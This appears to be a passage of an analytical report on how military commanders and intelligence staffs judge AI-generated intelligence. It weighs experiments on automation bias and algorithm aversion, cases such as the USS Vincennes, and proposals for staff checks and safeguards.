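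Some evidence suggests that slowing people down helps them judge AI advice. Tan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which well-designed delays helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice and made them less likely to rely on AI when they should not. In *A Slow Algorithm Improves Users’ Assessments of the Algorithm’s Accuracy*, Park, Barber and colleagues (2019) reported that people judged an algorithm's accuracy better when it responded slowly. They suggest that a slower response may be worthwhile when an algorithm helps with an important decision, such as whether to grant parole.

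But more time does not guarantee better judgment. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, the time people took barely correlated with their accuracy. Among those who saw only the model's explanation, people who took longer tended to be less accurate. They may have been struggling with harder claims, so the correlation does not prove that extra time is useless. It does suggest that an officer with an extra minute would gain little from rereading the machine's own explanation and would do better to open the film.

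### Long runs of correct output make people less watchful

An officer who has checked 100 items and found them all correct has good reason to trust the system more, but she may overestimate what she has learned. If the system were wrong 3 percent of the time, she would still have about a 5 percent chance of seeing 100 correct items in a row. At 5,000 items a day, that error rate would produce about 150 errors daily.

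Checking also becomes less rewarding as errors become rarer. If one item in 200 is wrong and a full check takes 20 minutes, a commander will spend an average of 67 hours on checks for every error she finds. She may reasonably stop checking and put the time to better use, unless the error would kill civilians or her own soldiers.

People also monitor less well when there is little to find. Since the 1940s, psychologists have found that people who watch a display for occasional signals tend to miss more of them as time goes on. Studies of visual search have found that people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is a problem for baggage screeners, who almost never see a weapon. In the experiment on constantly reliable automation that Lee and See review, even the better-performing group missed nearly half of the automation's failures.

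A more accurate system brings less benefit if its reviewers become less alert. As an invented example, suppose a system makes 10 errors in 100 items and reviewers catch 80 percent of them, so 2 errors get through. An improved version makes only 1 error in 100, but the reviewers, now less alert, catch 40 percent, so on average 0.6 errors get through. The improved version is still safer, but the errors reaching the commander have fallen by 70 percent, while the system's own errors have fallen by 90 percent.

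Trained teams can be affected too. Hay's essay for the Modern War Institute describes NASA experiments in which flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues. When the cues were wrong, these crews followed them more often, and talked less before deciding, than crews with paper checklists. The essay gives no figures, so the size of the effect is unclear. But a flight crew resembles a command staff more than volunteers answering trivia do, and the drop in conversation is worrying because staff members catch some mistakes by questioning each other.

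The artillery targeter who found himself clicking "accept, accept, accept" seems to fit this pattern. A long run of good results could explain why he gave up his early skepticism. But he does not say how many of the targets were right. If nearly all of them were, it was reasonable to accept nearly all of them, and any mistake he made was in not looking harder at the few that could have been wrong. He may also have been short of time or had little evidence to examine. Someone would have to put known errors in his queue and count how many he caught to tell these explanations apart.

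### What makes a commander ignore a good system

Quantity can also reduce trust. In the countryside example from the previous section, only 28 percent of the detector's flags were right. If an officer investigates five flags, there is about a 19 percent chance that all five are false alarms. She may then stop responding to the detector and miss the 190 military objects it correctly found.

A single visible error may be enough to make a commander distrust a system. Efendić and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people mistrusted algorithms, especially after seeing one fail. In their own experiments, where participants saw no failures, people generally rated the algorithm's forecasts as more accurate than a human colleague's. But even a good system soon makes a mistake that someone notices. If a system is right 95 percent of the time, an officer who checks 20 items has a 64 percent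 chance of finding at least one error. If she then returns to a method that is right 80 percent of the time, she will make four times as many mistakes.

Some people hesitate even when they have seen no error. Van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, asked people to look for bone fractures in X-rays and gave them advice that supposedly came from either an algorithm or a person. Participants took longer to respond when the advice was attributed to an algorithm. Looking for a fracture in an X-ray is similar to looking for a vehicle in an image, but hesitating for a few seconds is very different from a commander refusing to use a system.

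Overload can have the same result. Hay argues in his Modern War Institute essay that the volume of data can keep leaders from acting because they cannot pick out what matters, and that their staffs may struggle to explain what the data means. He presents this as a danger rather than an experimental finding. Still, a commander with 680 flags on her screen might plausibly fall back on the two patrol leaders she knows.

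Ignoring or overriding a machine can be more dangerous than relying on it. *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives the example of US Navy F/A-18 pilots launching by catapult from an aircraft carrier. The pilots watch closely, but the Navy tells them to keep their hands off the control stick during the launch, because the flight computer sets the aircraft's angle and a manual correction makes a crash more likely.

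The Navy can justify that rule because a launch is a narrow task that crews have repeated many times, and everyone sees within seconds whether it worked. Commanders rarely get such clear results from AI-generated intelligence, and they learn about false alarms much more often than omissions. If a detector flags a barn and a patrol finds only a tractor there, the patrol will report the false alarm. If the detector misses a launcher, or a summary leaves out the one report that contradicts it, the commander may never find out. She could therefore trust a useful detector too little because it often raises false alarms, and trust a well-written summary too much.

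## What experiments on AI advice in military decisions show

Most warnings about AI advice in war concern automation bias. By October 2024, nearly 60 countries had endorsed a political declaration that urges states to train military personnel against it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) cites several scholars who fear that decision-support systems could turn officers into passive recipients of the software's output. They include Dorsey and Bo, who wrote *AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems in the Joint Targeting Cycle* (2025). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) objects that legal and ethical scholars often assume automation bias without evidence. Shereshevsky argues that they overlook algorithm aversion, although people are often reluctant to rely on machines when the stakes are high.

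An army needs to know whether its officers more often trust AI advice too much or too little, because a remedy for one error can worsen the other. Training officers to doubt the software may reduce automation bias but may also lead them to ignore correct warnings. Only a few experiments have tested which error is more common in military tasks, and their results seem to conflict.

### West Point cadets and an aircraft-identification task

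In May 2025 Kahn and her co-authors tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians who were 25 or younger and had attended university, so that the two groups would be similar. The average age in both groups was about 22. The civilians came from a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, which Horowitz and Kahn ran in 2022 and published in 2024.

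Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds. In the five easier rounds, the picture showed enough for a careful person to answer correctly. In the harder rounds, one of the three features could be completely hidden.

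After participants gave a first answer, the screen usually showed advice from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst". The adviser was described as either having "undergone extensive testing and training" or still being in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right, so its accuracy did not depend on the adviser's supposed testing.

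The table shows the results for the easier rounds with AI advice, along with each group's accuracy in practice.

| Measure | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice, as a share of these rounds | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Followed wrong advice, when the advice was wrong (adjusted) | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Rejected right advice, as a share of these rounds | 44.4% | 45.1% |

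On either measure, cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians. The adjusted figures are more useful because the lower ones include rounds in which the AI was right, when there was no wrong advice to follow. The adjusted figures also account for age, sex, practice accuracy, and knowledge and opinions of AI. But cadets followed wrong advice only 20 times, so their true rate is uncertain. The 95 percent confidence interval is 4.4 to 12.1 percent for cadets and 15.0 to 21.3 percent for civilians.

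Cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when they were told the adviser had been extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an AI or a person made little difference to them. Civilians of the same age barely responded to either description. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. Giving more weight to a tested system is sensible, but the tested adviser in this experiment was no more accurate than the untested one. The result therefore shows that cadets respond to a claim about testing, not that they adjust their reliance to how often a system is right. A commander could likewise give more weight to a detector that its maker had tested extensively, but in a climate unlike the one where it is being used.

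Cadets followed wrong advice less often than civilians even though they trusted AI slightly more, averaging 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.59 for civilians. Cadets were also both more excited about AI and more worried about its dangers. When asked whether AI is more accurate than humans, cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points, while among civilians, those who agreed were ahead by 26.6 points.

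### How far the comparison with civilians holds

The civilians took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025. Kahn and colleagues argue that this gap matters little, because identifying an aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person's understanding of AI has probably changed little. Their argument is convincing about the ability to identify aircraft, but less convincing about the willingness to take an AI's advice, because by 2025 many people had used chatbots and seen them make mistakes. The cadets were also all at an American institution, whereas the civilians came from nine countries.

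A further difficulty is that the cadets were much better at the task. Civilians were right 52 percent of the time in practice, barely better than the 50 percent expected from guessing between two answers. If both answers are equally likely and the person and the AI make mistakes independently, the person should follow whichever of them is right more often when they disagree. A civilian who is right 52 percent of the time should therefore defer to an AI she believes is right 60 percent of the time, but a cadet who is right 77 percent of the time should not. Both would be behaving sensibly, but the civilian would follow more wrong advice.

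The adjusted figures weaken this objection because practice accuracy did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice, although five practice rounds are a crude measure of skill. Knowledge and experience of AI did not predict who followed wrong advice either, so West Point's teaching about AI is less likely to explain the difference. The cause could be military training more generally, or something about the 236 cadets who chose to take part out of 529 invited. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot establish the cause.

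The figures for rejecting correct advice warrant even more caution, because they probably include people who had no reason to change their answer. Kahn and colleagues counted cadets and civilians as rejecting the AI's correct advice in about 45 percent of trials, many times more often than they followed wrong advice, and concluded that aversion was more common than automation bias in both groups.

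The number of rounds suggests this. If 236 cadets each did five easier rounds and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, there should have been about 524 rounds with AI advice. The actual number, 516, is close enough that it appears to include every such round, even those in which the cadet and the AI agreed. The AI should have been right in about half of them, or 258. Cadets "rejected" its correct advice 229 times, which would be 89 percent of the time. In most of those cases, the cadet had probably already identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI agreed and kept the same answer, since it is hard to believe that cadets would resist correct advice so often.

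The same calculation roughly reproduces the figures for automation bias. If the advice was wrong in 258 rounds, cadets followed it in 20 of them, or 7.8 percent, close to the adjusted 8.3 percent. For civilians the calculation gives 18 percent, against an adjusted 18.2. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of aversion cannot separate distrust of the system from confidence in a first answer. If it also counts people who agreed with the AI, it is almost useless for estimating how common aversion was. The finding that cadets are less prone to automation bias does not depend on this measure.

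### Israeli personnel and a replica targeting system

Shereshevsky ran a larger study with Ryan Shandler of Georgia Tech and Michael Gross of the University of Haifa. Their paper, *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026), reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers replicated the interface and functions of a real AI targeting system to test combat decisions.

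Participants in a University of Haifa project judged intelligence that came from either AI or human analysts. The project's web page, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, describes two possibilities. Decision-makers might defer more to AI because it seems objective and efficient, or they might prefer human assessments because of AI's limitations and doubts about who is accountable.

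The second possibility proved correct. Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than from an AI system, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). The gap disappeared when participants received more detailed information. He reports no evidence of automation bias but warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

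The Israeli researchers compared how participants treated intelligence from AI and from people, whereas Kahn and colleagues compared each participant's final answer with the right one. Suppose officers approve 90 percent of the targets that human analysts propose and 80 percent of those that software proposes. They are averse to AI by the Israeli measure, but many of the software's targets that they approve could still be wrong. Officers who approved every target, whatever its source, would show no automation bias by the Israeli measure but a great deal by the cadet study's.

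It is also unclear whether the reluctance was a mistake. An officer should be more reluctant to act on AI-generated intelligence if it is less accurate than an analyst's work. Shereshevsky's summary gives neither the AI's accuracy nor the size of the gap, so it does not show how much useful advice participants turned down.

Extra information may have improved participants' judgment or only raised their confidence. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reprints the paper's abstract, in which the researchers say that explanatory features reduced aversion and encouraged more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. A reader commented below it that the scenarios in the second experiment included three pieces of source data. If participants used these to judge whether the target was real, their reliance improved. But the civilian experiments in the previous section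 found that long explanations can raise confidence without helping people tell right answers from wrong ones. To tell which happened, researchers would have to include targets that the source data contradicted and count how many participants noticed.

According to the same comment, men, political conservatives and people who felt vengeful toward the enemy tended to approve more strikes. If so, the source of the intelligence was only one influence on the decision. Two officers who trusted the software equally could still approve different numbers of strikes because they felt differently about the enemy.

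### Whether the Israeli result contradicts the reports from Gaza

The Israeli experiments seem hard to reconcile with reports about Lavender, software that Israel used in Gaza to search databases for suspected fighters. Another reader of Schneier on Security quotes the researchers citing reports that operators approved Lavender's suggestions in as little as 20 seconds, and wonders whether participants in the experiments behaved differently because they knew they were being studied.

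A 20-second approval may reflect automation bias but doesn't prove it. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* attributes the hurried reviews that investigative reporters described to a likely mix of automation bias, pressure to produce targets, and tired analysts. An officer who distrusts the software may still approve its targets quickly because his superiors expect a certain number by evening.

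The reports are also in dispute. Kahn and colleagues think early accounts of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They cite later *Washington Post* reporting and attribute Israel's use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had agreed to accept. If commanders accept a high rate of error, their subordinates can follow the rules exactly and still approve many wrong targets. An experiment on individual judgment would not detect this, because the commanders had already decided to accept the errors.

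### When people reverse their own judgments

Other experiments support the concern about automation bias. In two drone-warfare simulations, civilian volunteers decided from memory whether people were enemies or civilians and whether to kill them. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their decisions in most cases, and their accuracy fell substantially. Their confidence also rose when the robot agreed and fell when it disagreed.

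In the first simulation, it made no difference whether the robot was in the room or on a screen. In the second, participants trusted the most humanlike robot modestly more than the least humanlike one. How intelligent participants thought the robot was also affected how readily they reversed their decisions. An army could therefore change how much its officers rely on a system by making it seem more intelligent, even if its accuracy stayed the same.

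People could reasonably reverse themselves in these conditions if they believed the robot was more accurate than they were. Suppose a volunteer thinks her memory is right 70 percent of the time and the robot is right 80 percent of the time. If they disagree and her assumptions are correct, there is only a 37 percent chance that she is right, so she should change her answer. Her mistake is assuming the robot is 80 percent accurate when she has no way to test it. Officers can make the same mistake with a new system if they accept its advertised accuracy before comparing its output with known results.

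Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country study suggests that knowledge of AI also matters. Kahn and colleagues write that automation bias in the study resembled the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding. People who know more tend to use the system better. Across the full sample, participants were more likely to change their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested. However, only 25 of the 9,000 participants correctly answered both of the difficult questions about AI, so the study provides little evidence about real experts.

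Researchers have also surveyed military attitudes toward AI. Kahn and colleagues cite a study of cadets by Paul Lushenko and Robert Sparrow (2024) and a conjoint experiment in the US military by Lushenko (2025). In a conjoint experiment, participants compare descriptions that vary in several features at once, and the researcher estimates how much each feature affects their choices. Kahn and colleagues conclude from this work that some military groups trust AI in theory but have conservative views about how armed forces should use and oversee it. These views are relevant to what officers will accept in a new system, but they don't show how an officer will respond to its output with only seconds to decide.

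### Why the results differ

The table compares the three kinds of experiment. They differ in so many ways that comparing their main results cannot show whether automation bias or aversion is more common.

| Experiment | Participants | Could they check the advice? | What the researchers compared | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft identification | 236 cadets and 702 civilians | Yes, in the easier rounds | Final answers with the right answers | Cadets followed wrong advice less than half as often as civilians |
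| Replica targeting system | 2,015 Israeli military personnel | Better when they had more detail | Approval of AI and human intelligence | Participants preferred human intelligence, but not when they had more detail |
| Drone simulation | Civilian volunteers | No, they relied on memory | Decisions before and after a robot disagreed | Participants usually reversed their decisions |

Being able to check the AI's answer probably explains much of the difference. Cadets in the easier rounds could look at the wing and see that the AI was wrong, while volunteers in the drone simulation could compare the robot's opinion only with a fading memory. If so, the same officer could reject a bad vehicle label, because she can see the picture, but accept a bad assessment of enemy intent. No experiment here gave the same people both kinds of task, so this explanation is untested.

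Stakes also matter, but the Israeli experiments do not separate distrust of the software from concern for civilians. The software supplied intelligence for a strike, so either motive would have led a participant to refuse. Kahn and colleagues also cite research showing that people blame others more for harmful actions than for equally harmful inaction, which gives an officer another reason to refuse.

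A useful test would reverse the advice by having an AI warn that a building is full of civilians after an analyst has called it a military headquarters. If officers are averse to AI in general, they would give the warning too little weight and approve more strikes than if it had come from a person, but if they are cautious about killing civilians, they would accept it readily. The published summaries of the Israeli study do not describe such a test, so the study's result is not good evidence that distrust of AI will always protect civilians.

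The experiments also differ from a headquarters in when people see the advice. Cadets and drone volunteers gave their own answer before they saw any, so they had a judgment to defend. A user of Maven Smart System sees the detection before she has formed an opinion, and she may never ask herself what she would have called the object without the label. Counting how often people change their first answer cannot measure the label's effect on her judgment, because she gave no answer before seeing it.

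Telling people whether an adviser is a human or an AI can also affect the result. *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield*, an announcement from Britain's defense laboratory, Dstl, describes an October 2025 trial that withheld this information. Military medics reviewed how another "medic" had prioritized casualties and decided whether they would delegate to it. They learned only afterward that it was an AI, which the researchers had deliberately matched or mismatched to the medics' own priorities. This design can show whether people delegate more readily to a decision-maker who thinks as they do, without prejudice for or against machines affecting the result. If they do, a commander could come to rely on a system because it shares her assumptions, including the wrong ones. The announcement gives no results.

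### The USS *Vincennes*

On July 3, 1988, the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues present it as a case of algorithm aversion. In their account, the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification in favor of their own mistaken judgment.

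The US Navy's investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports part of this account. Aegis recorded the airliner climbing and transmitting a civilian transponder code, but crew members reported that it was descending toward the ship, and one reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He thought that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data might have played a major role.

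But Aegis supplied altitudes and transponder signals, and the crew had to identify the aircraft from them, so they were not overruling a system that had identified it as an airliner. The false military code probably came from another aircraft at Bandar Abbas, the airport that Flight 655 had just left, because an operator had left his equipment pointed at the airport instead of following the airliner. He matched a real signal to the wrong plane rather than rejecting correct data about the airliner.

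The case is therefore better evidence that people under stress can misread correct data than that they distrust machines. Someone needed to look at the altitude again and notice that it was rising, because more trust in Aegis would not have helped a sailor who believed he was reporting what it showed.

Aversion is still a real danger, though the *Vincennes* is a weaker example of it than Kahn and colleagues suggest. An article on US troops and AI from Brookings, a Washington research institute, warns that a lack of trust can slow the approval of targets and keep a system from delivering what its designers intended. It adds that the chain of command does not guarantee that service members will trust AI.

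### Conditions that no experiment has reproduced

None of these experiments had participants judge hundreds of items in a row. In the aircraft study, each participant received AI advice in four or five of the ten rounds on average, and about half of it was wrong. Reviewers in a headquarters might go through hundreds of correct items between errors. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. The cadets' low error rate may therefore rise after a week of using an accurate detector.

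Even if it did, it would still be too high to ignore. In the previous section's example, a system makes about 150 errors a day. If reviewers accepted wrong items at the cadets' adjusted rate of 8.3 percent, about 12 errors would get through each day, compared with about 27 at the civilians' rate. Better-trained reviewers would catch more than half of the errors that less capable ones let through, but commanders would still have to expect some every day.

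Participants faced no real consequences. Cadets earned a bonus worth 0.1 percent of their course points for completing the survey, whether or not they identified the aircraft correctly. Defense One (2026) reports that the researchers wanted to test whether the pressures of battle would make military personnel more inclined to trust faulty output, but the seven-second limit reproduced only one of those pressures, the shortage of time.

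Accountability could make officers rely on AI either more or less heavily. An officer who expects an inquiry may check the AI's advice more carefully, or may prefer to have a machine's recommendation on record. The Australian Army Research Centre describes the pessimists' argument that soldiers who can blame their technological aids will take less care to prevent mistakes. Researchers could test the effect of accountability by telling some participants that they will have to justify each decision to a superior, and others that the system's developer is responsible for errors.

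Senior commanders are also missing from the experiments on actual decisions. Cadets will become second lieutenants, the army's most junior officers, and may need decades to reach high command. A general has far more experience of war and of being misled by reports, but may have used AI less. Kahn and colleagues call for similar tests with sergeants, officers from other services, and mid- and late-career officers. They also suggest experiments with teams, partly because an army's standing procedures could require people to rely on a system more than its accuracy warrants. People who follow such procedures may rely too much on the system without being biased themselves.

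Teams also matter because a commander often receives AI-generated intelligence after several people have selected, shortened and discussed it, and she may not know which parts came from software. The *Vincennes* had one of the most advanced combat systems of its day, but its captain relied heavily on what his crew told him the system showed. Participants in the aircraft study, by contrast, saw the advice themselves and decided alone.

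## How the staff selects and vouches for machine output

A commander who cannot check the evidence herself can assess the people who did. She tells her intelligence staff what she needs to know, the staff decides which reports answer her and how much to trust them, and she judges the officer who briefs her. Armies developed this arrangement for reports from people, but it can also work for AI-generated intelligence, though only if the staff adds knowledge that did not come from the software.

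### Questions that decide what reaches the commander

The US Army calls a commander's most important questions about the enemy "priority intelligence requirements". *Priority Intelligence Requirement Management in Divisions and Corps* (Cline, 2025) describes how a staff turns them into collection tasks. If the commander asks whether the enemy will counterattack across a river within three days, analysts list indicators, such as bridging equipment moving forward. Specialists then write narrower requests with a time and a place, for example whether bridging trucks are in a certain wood between midnight and six. Collection managers assign a drone or satellite to look. The staff drafts the priority intelligence requirements, but the commander approves and ranks them.

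These questions also filter what reaches the commander. A report of a bridging truck will make the morning briefing, while one of a new fuel depot elsewhere may not. The commander approved this filter and can change it. But Cline, an army major writing for the service's lessons-learned center, finds that staffs often manage the questions badly. They write them too broadly, leave them to one section and seldom update them. Software can make an outdated question more harmful because it will keep finding matches. A commander who asked about bridges on Monday could receive 60 detections of bridging equipment on Thursday, after the enemy has decided to use helicopters instead.

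A ranking algorithm adds a second filter, and there may be nobody in the headquarters who knows exactly how it ranks items. The staff can test it by counting how many of the top-ranked items bear on any of the commander's questions. They can also list the questions for which it returned no items. The commander may need to send a patrol to answer those, since a lack of items could mean that the enemy is absent or that no sensor covered the area.

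### Grading the source and judging the officer

NATO forces commonly grade a report with a letter and a number. The letter, from A to F, rates the reliability of the source, mainly from its record. The number, from 1 to 6, rates the credibility of the information, mainly from how well it agrees with other evidence. B2 means a usually reliable source and information that is probably true, while F and 6 mean that the staff cannot judge. The grades are separate because a reliable source can pass on a rumor and an unreliable one can be right, but US Army research in the 1960s and 1970s found that analysts tended to raise or lower both together.

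The scale is hard to apply to software. A detector could rate a B over desert and a D over snow, and a new version has no record, so it should stay at F until the staff has compared its output with known results. The number can mislead too, because a grade of 1 requires confirmation from independent sources and several entries on the platform may rest on the same film. Because a language-model summary is not a source in this sense, the staff has to grade the reports it draws on and judge separately whether it represents them fairly.

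The staff also states how confident it is in its overall assessment, and the commander decides how far to believe the officer presenting it. She can draw on his record and his answers to her questions. Colin Powell, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff from 1989 to 1993, required his intelligence officers to tell him what they knew, what they did not know and what they thought, and always to say which was which. An officer who follows this rule with AI-generated intelligence may have very little to report as known. If he has seen only the label, he knows that a detector flagged an object at a farm, but he only thinks that the object is a launcher.

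David Petraeus regularly challenged intelligence assessments when he commanded in Iraq and Afghanistan, according to an article in War on the Rocks, a national-security magazine. When he became director of the CIA, he ordered analysts at its headquarters to consult intelligence specialists in the theater of war. That order did more than questioning could because it sent the analysts to people with different information. The article also notes that what commanders learned in their own meetings often never entered intelligence reports. Software that works from those reports would lack that information too.

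Powell's own experience shows how questioning can fail. Before his speech to the United Nations on Iraq's weapons in February 2003, he spent several days at the CIA reviewing the evidence. He still presented claims about mobile weapons laboratories that came from an informant who had made them up. Some intelligence officials doubted the informant, but their doubts did not reach Powell. Similarly, an honest, well-prepared officer who has read only a model's summary may be unable to tell his commander about a report the summary left out.

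Staffs can also distort what they pass upward. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, writes that American units in Vietnam exaggerated the number of enemy dead to please their superiors. They did so even though, in a historical study he cites, only 2 percent of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure of success. A headquarters that rewards officers for the number of targets they approve should likewise expect them to approve more.

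### When the analyst uses the same software

"Confirmed by an analyst" can mean several things. The countryside detector described earlier raised 680 flags, of which 190 were right. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that three analysts check those flags. The first studies the film before he sees the detector's label. He confirms 90 percent of the military objects and wrongly confirms 10 percent of the harmless ones. The second sees the label first, and it sways him enough that he wrongly confirms half of the harmless objects. The third accepts every label.

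| How the analyst works | Military objects confirmed | Harmless objects confirmed | Confirmed flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studies the film, then sees the label | 171 | 49 | 78% |
| Sees the label, then studies the film | 171 | 245 | 41% |
| Accepts every label | 190 | 490 | 28% |

The commander sees the word "confirmed" in all three cases, but the third analyst has added no information to the detector's output. To find out which kind of analyst she has, she has to ask what he looked at and in what order. Asking whether he agrees with the software won't help, because all three would say yes.

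Consulting more people may not help if they all use the same platform. An analyst who doubts a label may check it against the fused map and the written summary, but both already include the detection. A neighboring headquarters may see the same symbol, since Maven Smart System now runs across US commands. Several officers can therefore agree on a detection that is based on one blurred frame.

### Twenty people compared with two thousand

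A small staff also has fewer people who might notice a mistake. The best-known evidence that AI allows a small staff is Probasco's comparison of the 18th Airborne Corps's targeting cell of about 20 people with the Iraq-war cell of more than 2,000. The older cell is a demanding standard because, according to Probasco, it is widely viewed as the most efficient in American military history.

Probasco says that the smaller cell matched the older one's performance, but she does not define performance or give either cell's speed, output or error rate. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, without attributing their remarks, and watched one development exercise. General Michael Kurilla, who championed the project, judged it by the efficiency of targeting. The comparison therefore most plausibly concerns how quickly the cells processed targets,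 and it does not show that they were right equally often.

The conditions also differed, since the Iraq cell worked in a war and the corps demonstrated its performance in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets. The count of 20 may also leave out people whose work the cell needed, because some of the work had moved from the cell to software and AI companies. At least 21 of these companies helped develop the system, and company engineers worked beside the soldiers, taught them to use it and collected their complaints.

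The comparison is still reasonable evidence that 20 people can run a process that once took many more, but weak evidence that they can vouch for the results as well. In their favor, the operators disabled algorithms when they noticed that accuracy had dropped. Many of them had started out as skeptics, and they evidently still knew what good output looked like.

### Whether analysts lose the skill

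That ability comes from experience, and it was useful. In 2024 Manson reported for Bloomberg that human analysts in the corps identified objects correctly 84 percent of the time, compared with about 60 percent for Maven. An analyst who has spent years looking at unlabeled film can notice that a detector is doing badly, but a recruit who has only seen film with boxes drawn on it may not.

In *Fighting with Data*, Pfaff (2026) warns that reliance on AI can erode cognitive skills until they are too hard to regain when people need them. The warning is plausible, but he does not measure the loss.

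Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied a similar visual task in medicine, at four Polish centers where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in live video of the bowel. In examinations done without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4 percent before the centers introduced it to 22.4 percent after. The researchers did not assign doctors to use AI at random, so changes in patients or workload could explain part of the drop. A headquarters could test its analysts for a similar decline by having them work one shift a month without the software, on film whose contents the examiners know.

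Pfaff also describes how the staff could spend more time testing what the picture means and deciding how much risk to accept once machines sort and correlate the data. This would help officers who already know how to assemble the picture by hand, but it is less clear how their successors would learn to test a picture they have never had to assemble.

### The triage trap

Even a skilled analyst can judge only what he sees. Eli Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist who supports US special operations forces, argues in *The Triage Trap* (2026) that the more serious failure comes before any judgment, when software selects which options people consider. He distinguishes this from automation bias, in which a commander sees several targets and gives too much weight to the one the software recommends. In the triage trap, she sees only one target and is asked only to approve it.

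Suppose a model scores four explanations for trucks outside a school: a headquarters, a supply point, a clinic and a shelter for displaced families. The screen shows only "headquarters, 71 percent". A commander trained to doubt such scores may ask for another look at the headquarters, but nothing on the screen would make her think of the clinic.

Talbert's evidence is mostly illustrative, as he acknowledges. In a training exercise in which he played for the enemy side, his team used AI to monitor a hotel's cameras for members of the opposing team. One of them left by a side exit with his head lowered, wearing a simple disguise, and the AI ranked that camera's footage below stronger matches from elsewhere. An analyst found him only after another sensor suggested that he had left, by rewinding the footage and recognizing his uneven walk. Talbert also cites public accounts of Chinese exercises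 in which decoys drew strikes away from real forces. An enemy who learns how an algorithm ranks material can feed it false signs that it will rank highly and disguise real activity so that it ranks low.

Matei and Reed (2025), in *Mission Command’s Asymmetric Advantage Through AI-Driven Data Management*, take nearly the opposite view. They want AI to condense what reaches each level of command, and they cite research which found that more information improves decisions up to a point and then makes them worse. Their article opens with a Ukrainian intelligence officer looking at an uncluttered display of enemy markers, threat levels and confidence scores. The AI suggests that a halted column may be an artillery staging point, and he requests a strike without needing the full feeds. Matei and Reed present this as good command, though Talbert would want to know what else the column could have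 been.

Their positions are partly compatible, because a commander can receive fewer items and still see as many explanations of each one. Staffs have always shortened what they present, but a human analyst can usually say what else he considered. He can't do that if the software dropped the alternatives before he saw them.

Talbert's main remedy is for doctrine to name the decisions in which software must show competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty, even at the cost of speed. He adds several safeguards for the people who then decide:

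- Where staffing allows, the person who finds a target should not be the one who authorizes the attack.
- The system should hide its confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment.
- Questioning a target should take no more clicks than approving it.
- The person authorizing a strike should state in one sentence why this target meets the criteria now.

He accepts that these steps take people and time, that units under pressure will find ways around them, and that the sentence can become a formality. He would relax them in missile defense, where seconds matter. He doesn't estimate the staff time needed, but if the steps took five minutes per target, checking the 340 or so targets that US forces struck on an average day early in the Iran war would take about 28 hours, or three and a half working shifts. Checking 5,000 candidates would take 52 shifts. A five-minute delay would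 matter little for a fixed building but could be too long for a mobile launcher.

The simpler version covers only the targets that commanders are about to strike, but the trap works on candidates that dropped out earlier, so the staff would also have to bring some of those back. A requirement to show alternatives is also easy to meet with poor ones. A model that has misclassified an ambulance as a military truck may produce three explanations that all depend on that mistake.

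### Whether "fit" can be measured

For questions such as enemy intent, which have no answer to check against, Pfaff would judge how well the whole arrangement of people, software, data and procedures fits the situation. In his opening example, a model flags armored vehicles in a valley because they are too spread out for a defense and too irregular for an attack. The soldiers suggest that the formation could be a feint or could be protecting something valuable, such as air defenses. They adjust the model to search for radio signals and supply movements that would support either idea, and it refines its analysis as evidence arrives. Nobody could calculate this group's past accuracy on that exact question, but one can still ask whether it noticed the oddity, considered more than one explanation and revised its view when it should have.

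Pfaff's argument is more practical than searching for software that explains itself fully. He points out that commanders already use and trust tools whose inner workings they do not understand, because the tools are calibrated and used under set procedures, in a professional culture of checking and challenge. On this view, commanders should trust even an accurate model less if nobody in the headquarters challenges it.

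He lists 13 measures, grouped by whether the system represents the situation well, supports plausible explanations, and leads to good decisions that improve with feedback. At least one has an exact formula. To judge how well a system detects anomalies, he suggests the F1 score, which combines precision *P* (the share of flags that are right) with recall *R* (the share of real cases that the system finds):

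F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

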